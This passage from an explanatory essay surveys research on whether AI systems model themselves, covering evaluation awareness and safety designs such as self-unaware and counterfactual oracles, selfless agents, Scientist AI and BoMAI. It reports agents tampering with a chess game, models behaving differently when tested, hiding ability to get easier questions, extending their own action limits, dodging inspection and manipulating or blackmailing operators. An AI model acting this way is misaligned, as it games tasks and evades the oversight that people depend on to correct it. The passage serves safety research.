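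Asking the question may have helped the models, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Writing style also affected the answers. Every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings.

Other evidence does not depend on asking the model. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the model's rate of mentioning being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of six models, and in all six it could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and warns that different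 measures capture different kinds of awareness.

Recognising a test does not require special access to oneself, since people can tell that a conversation looks like a test of an AI system without being that system. In a 2025 comparison by Needham and colleagues, cited in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model did worse at this than a simple human baseline. Recognising a test is not enough for a model to conclude that it is the system being tested and that the result may affect what its developers do with it.

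Behaving differently during tests is weak evidence that a model's world model includes the model itself. The model might be more careful in test-like conversations because training rewarded care in similar ones. It might also reason that developers will alter it if it misbehaves. Only the second explanation requires the model to identify itself, but either would make the test misleading.

### What general competence requires

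An agent that can do almost anything might seem to need a model of almost everything, itself included. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove part of this idea in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving the goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem is that the agent's choices reveal the probability P of each change in its environment, with an error of at most

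√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose the agent achieves goals of 101 steps at least half as often as the best possible agent would, so δ is 0.5. For an event with probability 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. If the agent does as well on goals of 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01.

The proof offers the agent choices between two goals it cannot achieve together. For example, a robot will try a stiff door 100 times and must aim either for more than k successes or for k at most. A competent robot aims for whichever is more likely. If it switches from the first goal to the second when k reaches about 70, an observer can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. The observer doesn't have to look inside the robot, and the robot's designers need not have given it an explicit world model.

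The result holds only for goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at achieving immediate goals even when we can infer nothing about these probabilities from its choices. They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

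The theorem leaves open whether the model includes the agent, because the model covers only what counts as the environment's state. A program that could achieve every such goal in a game would need a model of the game, but not of its own processor. If the state includes a robot's battery, the robot must learn how its actions affect the battery. If the state includes the screen that displays the agent's answers, the agent must predict a different screen for each answer, and so must identify its output.

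The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent shutdown because the agent could never leave that state. It allows temporary halts, but the agent may not need to know about rare ones. If a halt has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the theorem allows the agent that handles 101 steps an error of about 0.006. This is six times the true probability, so the agent could treat the halt as impossible.

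The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state, whereas most programs can observe little of their own hardware. Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows that a world model is present in the agent's choices but does not show that the agent uses it for planning. A capable agent in the physical world may well need to model the computers its tasks depend on, but the theorem gives no reason for it to model the computer it runs on differently from any other.

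### Two chess players

A language-model agent told to win at chess has a much larger space of possible plans than a chess engine. The engine compares legal moves. The agent's world model may include the same rules, but it also includes the facts that a computer is keeping track of the game, that the opponent may be a program, and that programs can be changed. In experiments, some such agents tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay their opponent.

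Suppose such an agent estimates a 1% chance of beating a strong engine fairly and a 40% chance of winning by tampering. Tampering is the better plan if the agent considers only the result, but if it understands the instruction to mean a fair win, tampering has no value and it should keep playing. An engine doesn't have this choice, because tampering is not among its moves.

The agent could find the plan without representing itself. It only needs to represent the game as something on a computer and have some action that affects that computer. So domain closure, rather than self-exclusion, keeps the engine from tampering.

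### A boundary in software and a boundary in knowledge

Language-model agents have a boundary that resembles the engine's separation from its world. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a learned model writes text and ordinary software around it, the runtime, turns some of that text into actions such as searching the web or running code. The runtime also controls which tools are available, what the agent remembers and when it stops. The "Cartesian cut" is the interface between the model and the runtime. Information about the runtime's current settings reaches the model only when the runtime includes it in the input.

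This boundary limits what the model can do, but the model can still learn about the runtime. Suppose the runtime ends every job after 50 actions and never displays the limit. The runtime's public documentation may have been in the model's training data. The model may find notes from earlier jobs that all break off at the same point. Or its developers may train it on complete jobs and reward only saved work, in which case training will favour saving before the fiftieth action. The limit then affects what the model has learned or does, although the model still cannot change it.

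Conversely, a runtime might let a model edit the agent's settings without indicating that they are its own. To finish a long job, the model could then raise the limit on the number of actions, just as it might extend the deadline for any other program, and so keep itself running without having identified itself. By contrast, the rover's planner represents its own sleep in detail but cannot cancel the windows in which its operators send commands.

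According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the software boundary exists however the model was trained, but training can make it less important. When developers train agents on the results of long sequences of actions, the model learns when to stop, which tools to use and how to recover from errors. The runtime can still block an action, but it controls less of what the agent does. Developers can read a stopping rule in the runtime's code, but they have to run tests to find out what stopping rule a model has learned, and those tests are less informative if the model can recognise them.

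## Designs meant to keep a capable system from modelling itself

A model can learn about itself from its training data, its prompt or its own output. A designer who wants a system without self-knowledge therefore has to remove that knowledge or stop it from affecting what the system does. Most proposals for doing this concern oracles, systems built only to answer questions or make predictions. People act on an oracle's answers, so a capable one could in principle choose answers that keep it running or bring it easier questions.

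### An oracle with no concept of itself

The earlier example of a supercomputer in Mexico comes from *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 post by the researcher Steve Byrnes. He calls a system self-unaware if its world model gives no special status to the system, to any part of it or to anything it causes. The world model may therefore describe the supercomputer but must not identify it as the system itself.

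Users cannot simply ask such a system a question, because its world model contains no question addressed to it and no answer that it is about to give. Instead, they write ordinary software that searches the world model. Byrnes's example is a search for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years. The search might return a scenario in which a university scientist finds that two therapies combined cure every cancer. The software writes this to disk and stops, and people then try the combination.

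A scenario's description can leave out something important, such as a plague that ends cancer by killing everyone. Byrnes would have users ask follow-up questions about how the treatment affects lifespan and cells. They could also reject any scenario that the model gives an extremely low probability.

Success creates another problem, because once newspapers report the cure, the world model will include a famous oracle in Mexico. When users next search for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most likely scenario may be that the scientists in Mexico consult their oracle. The system then has to predict the answer of a machine that is actually itself, and if it wrongly predicts that the machine will manipulate people, it will output a manipulative answer. Byrnes thinks this error is very unlikely, but he suggests limiting the search to cures found by people with no access to an AI oracle.

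To keep the system self-unaware, he proposes a barrier between data that describes the world and introspective data, such as which memory register the program has just written to or what subject it is processing. Programmers would label each variable as one kind or the other, and a tool would check that no introspective value reaches the world model, much as a compiler can reject a program that adds a number to a word.

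Byrnes explains in a reply to a commenter that a system can learn how its decisions affect the world only if it knows both what it did (it wrote a 1 to a register) and what followed (the programmers saw the 1 and changed their plans). Hiding what followed is very hard, because the programmers' behaviour can leave traces anywhere in the data. The barrier is meant to hide what the system did, which is a problem of software and hardware design. If the barrier holds, the system cannot work out which output would keep its computer on, so it cannot deliberately preserve itself, copy itself or manipulate its users. It could still return a harmful plan, as the solver did with the bridge formula.

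The system can gain some self-knowledge even if no introspective variable leaks through the barrier. If newspapers print enough of the oracle's answers, the system may learn from them that the machine in Mexico answers as its own world model would, which is the regularity at issue in the dispute about compression. It would then need only one more inference to identify the machine as itself.

### Objections and corrections

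Byrnes soon withdrew two of his examples. One was any program that takes an input, does a fixed calculation and returns an output. The other was an idealised computer that uses Solomonoff induction to find the best predictor of everything on the internet. The computer only chooses a predictor, and that predictor might have a concept of itself even if the procedure for choosing it does not. This second correction matters more for real systems, because engineers may likewise understand a training algorithm well without knowing whether the network it produces has a concept of itself.

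A commenter raised the most serious objection, that nobody can tell in advance whether a system will be self-unaware. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training may well produce that knowledge. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone knew how to build one. Byrnes accepted that his arguments were not airtight. He replied that if designers set up the search for predictors correctly, the best one might not recognise its own processing, but he offered no way to check this.

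Another commenter pointed out that outer selection could still act on such oracles. If many groups run prediction projects, and some of the projects have biases that make their operators less likely to close them, the surviving projects will tend to have those biases. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the features they like from one camera to the next, which nobody considers dangerous. The comparison holds only if the engineers can see what they are copying, and a bias in a large predictor may be hard to detect.

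In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (August 2019), Byrnes called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary". If developers fix the training data and its order beforehand, training only adjusts a network towards the answer it should have given, and never rewards a prediction for making later data easier to predict.

Later that month he became less confident. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he imagines researchers who ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells and then train it on papers about whatever it names. Suppose the system considers pyrite 60% likely to be the right answer and hematite 40%, but gives papers about pyrite a plausibility score of 0.1 and papers about hematite 0.5. If it judges each answer together with the papers that would follow, pyrite gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and hematite gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so it answers "hematite" partly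 because of what it will read next.

This is a reasoning error, because if the answer "pyrite" guarantees a paper about pyrite, the oddness of that paper is not evidence against pyrite. A commenter argued that a system with consistent probabilities would not make this error, and that ordinary training would not encourage it. Byrnes agreed that it was illogical, but he expected practical systems to rely on rules of thumb, as people do, and saw no way to guarantee that they would never make the error.

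In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes called the term "self-awareness" his first and biggest mistake. He argued instead that what matters is whether any step of a computation happens because of its expected effects outside the intended algorithm. He called such steps "4th-wall-breaking". A system could learn to predict a record of its own internal activity, as it would predict anything else, without ever trying to change it. That system would know a good deal about itself and still be safe in this sense.

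The training method affects whether memory corruption that lowers a network's recorded error persists. Let f(θ) be the error that the training program should calculate for a network with settings θ, and F(θ) the error it actually records. The two are equal unless running the network corrupts the computer's memory, which certain patterns of memory access can do. Suppose one network has f = 5 but corrupts the memory so that F = 0. Trial and error selects for low F, so it would keep that network and try variations on it. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses the intended program to calculate how each setting affects f. It therefore adjusts the settings to reduce f and has no tendency to preserve the corruption.

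Byrnes admits that the barrier is imperfect. Some people come to believe that they live in a simulation, and a few may try to influence whoever runs it, although nothing in their upbringing rewarded them for this. A predictor might do something similar. He thinks training would not encourage this, since a network that cannot plan in the real world would be simpler and predict just as well. A commenter replied that the abilities needed for prediction may also be enough for planning, and neither of them had evidence to settle it.

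### Oracles that ignore their own influence

Other designs let an oracle include itself in its model of the world but try to keep its influence out of its predictions. In the 2023 post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores how its prediction will affect the world. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its prediction did not influence the world, for instance because nobody read it until after the event.

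An oracle can be counterfactual without being consequence-blind. A person asked who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman knows the question is about fiction but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe an imaginary world in a way that influences the real one. An oracle could also predict the real world, and even model the computer it runs on, yet be consequence-blind because it does not connect that computer with the prediction it is making.

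The town whose drivers queue for petrol shows why training data cannot settle which kind of oracle a developer has. As before, published forecasts of 10% and 98% both come true. Suppose also that 5% of drivers would queue if nobody saw a forecast. Training might produce any of these three oracles:

| What the oracle has learned to do | Its published forecast | Drivers who then queue |
|---|---|---|
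| Predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast | 5% | 7.5% |
| Start from 5% and adjust until the forecast would come true | 10% | 10% |
| Choose the forecast that makes drivers most predictable | 98% | 98% |

All three give the same answers on historical records, because none of their forecasts could have affected events that were already over. They therefore have the same training error, and more historical data won't distinguish them. Their answers differ only once people start reading the forecasts.

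Rubi and Johannes see some reason to hope that training may favour honest reporting. An oracle that reports its honest estimate needs fewer steps than one that also works out which report would score best, and the extra steps bring no benefit in training. But honest reporting does not determine which forecast an oracle gives when either of two would come true if given.

Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for a counterfactual oracle instead trains the oracle only on a small, random share of its predictions, which the operators hide until the events are over. In the petrol example, this would reward a forecast of 5%. The method can fail if someone who wants the hidden answer asks the same question in other words. The second answer can influence drivers, and the hidden forecast will then be scored on a world that the oracle has affected.

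Two counterfactual oracles can also undo each other's separation. Suppose two companies each have one, and each oracle assumes its own forecast is hidden but people will read the other's. If the first forecasts 5%, the second forecasts 5 + 2.5 = 7.5%. The first then forecasts 8.75%, and the forecasts approach 10%, the self-fulfilling forecast that hiding was meant to avoid. If one oracle had started at 60%, the forecasts would have approached 98%.

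An oracle could instead predict a world in which oracles are impossible. That would prevent the loop, but nobody can collect training data from such a world. Rubi and Johannes also suggest imagining a world where a simple formula replaces the oracle. If the formula always forecasts 12%, the oracle predicts that 5 + 6 = 11% of drivers will queue. This imagined world is close to the real one, and there is no loop.

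### Removing AI from the training data

Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that does not know it exists, since it would have no reason to consider its own influence. They doubt that developers could reliably delete that knowledge from a trained network. Developers could instead censor the training data, but they point out that a system might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as machines being able to make predictions.

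Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, where he called it "utterly impossible" to keep a system from knowing what advanced AI is and how people use it. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* described a smaller version of the problem at a former employer, which sold information about advertising. The company removed personal details from its data well enough to meet the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity down to three people on average.

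Weak clues add up in the same way. Suppose developers delete every document that mentions AI from a model's training data, and the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that machines now write much of the world's text. Sales of processors, new power stations and changes in writing style each double those odds. Ten independent clues of this strength bring the odds to about even, and twenty bring them to about 1,000 to 1. A more capable model will detect more clues, so filtering is least reliable for the most capable systems, which cause the most concern.

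Filtering works better for facts that a model cannot infer from other facts. A model might infer that operators monitor systems like it, but not that they read the logs on Tuesdays or which questions they use in tests. Withholding such details could prevent a model from timing its behaviour to avoid inspection, even if it knows it is an AI. But the prompt can still supply them later, and the data from an oracle's own use may contain them.

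A useful experiment would test inference as well as recall. Researchers could train two models on the same text, except that one never sees documents about AI, and ask both what AI systems are. They would then give the filtered model indirect clues and see whether it could work out the answer. If it still failed, that would be some evidence that it could not recover the missing information, whereas failing without clues would show only that it lacked the information.

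### Discarding output that refers to the agent

The 2023 proposal for selfless agents allows a language model to learn about AI but discards any output that refers to the model itself. A second call to the same model checks each output for self-reference, and the program tries again if it finds any. The same model does both jobs so that the writer cannot hide a reference that the checker would miss but the writer could later understand.

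The program also requires an explanation of every action, to catch plans that protect the agent without mentioning it, like the earlier one to prevent internet outages. A separate call explains the result before it goes into long-term memory, which the agent cannot erase. If a later check finds self-reference in that memory, the program shuts the agent down permanently.

One argument is that an agent that keeps protecting itself will eventually be caught. If each check independently misses 20% of self-references, five self-references in a row will all escape only 0.03% of the time. But the checks all use the same model, so they may miss the same self-references. If the model cannot detect 1% of self-references, those will still escape after a thousand checks.

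The author admits that the design does not reduce power-seeking, and has no solution if the agent builds another agent without the restriction. The design also creates a new vulnerability, since an opponent could destroy a selfless agent by making it write about itself. A user might even destroy it by repeatedly threatening to switch it off.

### Choosing a rule instead of an action

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* proposes structural agents, which do represent one part of themselves, the rule that turns their internal states into actions. A structural agent compares whole rules by how good they are as rules and then does what the best one prescribes, whereas an ordinary planner compares actions by their consequences.

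Suppose an AI assistant is designed to earn high ratings from a supervisor. An honest report would earn a 7, while a moving claim to be conscious would earn a 9. An ordinary planner would make the claim because it earns the higher rating. A structural agent instead chooses between rules, based on how the supervisor would rate each one. "Report honestly" gets an 8 and "say whatever raises my rating" gets a 1, so the agent reports honestly. This blocks direct manipulation of the supervisor, though the agent might still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

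One difficulty is that a rule's score depends on which questions the agent expects. Suppose an agent matches the ideal answer on all easy questions and on 60% of hard ones. If people see its full ability, half their questions are hard and it scores 80%. If it pretends to manage only 40% of hard questions, people ask hard ones 10% of the time and it scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 94%. An agent that takes this effect into account will hide its ability. The proposed fix is to make the agent treat each question as fixed and certain, but how to make an agent believe it has no influence over the questions is still an open problem.

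The design also assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its world, but no such boundary physically exists. The post notes that people kept acting sensibly after learning they were made of atoms, so an AI might too. But it might instead come to see "become a different kind of agent" as one more available action. Even if developers rewarded good behaviour and got it, they could not confirm that they had a structural agent, because an ordinary planner can behave the same way throughout training.

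### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. To rule out hidden influence, the system can make its predictions for a simulated world in which it does not exist or has no effect. It also keeps no lasting memory of its interactions, which should make it harder for it to work out its own situation.

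*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) moves the safeguard to the training process. It allows the system to predict the effects of its own answers but excludes any training signal that depends on those effects. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and use only that dataset to choose between versions. If they later observe what its answers caused, they may add the observations to the data for a future predictor, but may not use them to reward the current one.

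The dataset also separates claims from facts. If a character in a novel begs not to be switched off, the dataset records that the novel contains this plea. The predictor has to explain why someone wrote it, whereas an ordinary language model learns to write such pleas.

In the petrol example, this predictor would estimate that 10% of drivers will queue if the town publishes a forecast of 10%, and 98% if it publishes 98%. Separate software, whose rules people can inspect, would then choose which forecast to publish. A guardrail also withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system gives no answer and 1% if it answers. The odds rise about tenfold, which increases their natural logarithm by 2.3, so a guardrail that limits this increase to 1 would withhold the answer.

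Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When untrained predictors are grouped by training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

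They expect R to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way. If 12 safety checks each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all 12 would fail in one case in a trillion. But errors can have a common cause. If one flaw, present in 10% of predictors, made all 12 checks wrong, they would all fail in 10% of cases. The theorem does not supply values for R and C, so the strength of the safety case depends on arguments that they are small.

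Training might accidentally create an internal planner with goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a planner would have to distort many safety checks, so it would belong to the rare group that the bound covers. They do not claim to know how to find out everything a network knows, and their guarantee does not cover agents that people build around the predictor.

### An agent in a sealed room

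A design can also remove an agent's reason to seek power without limiting what it knows about itself. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent called BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It works in episodes of fixed length and tries to maximise only its reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends.

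Suppose an episode has 100 steps and good work earns 0.5 points a step, for a total of 50. At step 20, the agent could persuade the operator to leave and seize a data centre for it. However well the plan went, the agent would keep the 10 points it had earned and get nothing more, so it continues working. Unlike AIXI, it gains nothing by taking control of the outside world, because its rewards are already fixed by the time it could do so.

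Cohen and colleagues intend the argument to hold even if the agent becomes omniscient, so the agent may know about its hardware, its operator and its off switch. Its world model may cover everything, but the argument relies on closure of the reward, which depends only on what happens in the room. Protecting itself inside the room can still increase the agent's reward. An agent with 80 steps left stands to lose 40 points if the operator leaves, so it has a reason to persuade the operator to stay.

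The agent must also learn that outside events do not affect its reward. A mistaken world model could fit all the agent's experience and still predict that outside events will matter. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model of this kind needs more memory than a correct one, and they give less initial weight to models that use more memory. If each extra bit of memory halved a model's weight, ten extra bits would reduce the weight about a thousandfold. If the penalty for memory use is severe enough, the agent very probably settles on harmless models eventually. The proof does not cover the agent's behaviour before then, although Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards.

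They also consider blackmail, where the agent could threaten some disaster outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. But the agent could affect the outside world only through the operator, who could make the threat empty by leaving and doing nothing.

### The cost in usefulness

The isolation that BoMAI relies on for safety limits what it can do. It can help with a proof that an operator can check in the room, but it cannot run a two-year drug trial and learn from the results within an episode. The operator may also reward a convincing answer that is wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against that answer. The algorithm requires far more computation than any real computer can provide.

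A self-unaware oracle may be a worse predictor. Byrnes notes in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* that it helps a system to be able to trace where its beliefs came from. A system that cannot examine its own learning may fail to discard a belief that came from a single joke article. Byrnes later lost interest in building advanced AI from prediction alone, mainly because he came to think it would also need reinforcement learning, which trains a system through the results of its actions.

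Counterfactual oracles give accurate answers to a slightly wrong question. In the petrol example, the error was only 2.5 percentage points. But Rubi and Johannes point out that predictions about a world without AI would be little use for designing policies to delay advanced AI, even if they produced good research on other subjects. Training on hidden answers is also slow, since an oracle that answers 1,000 questions a month and hides 1% of its answers gets ten new training examples a month.

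Filtering out information about AI would make a system less useful for AI research, including safety research. The selfless agent needs at least one extra model call per output, and it is unsuitable for cars and robots, which have to keep track of their own bodies. Its author suggests using it as one part of a larger system, for example to write code. A structural agent needs someone to judge entire rules, which is harder than judging single answers.

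Scientist AI can answer a wide range of questions, but it withholds some answers and needs other software to act on the rest. That software could turn it into an agent. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* expected that somebody would soon turn any oracle with a powerful model of the world into an agent, because agents are so useful. Byrnes agreed that the temptation to build agents would never go away, but hoped that a safe oracle could at least help people prepare for what came next.
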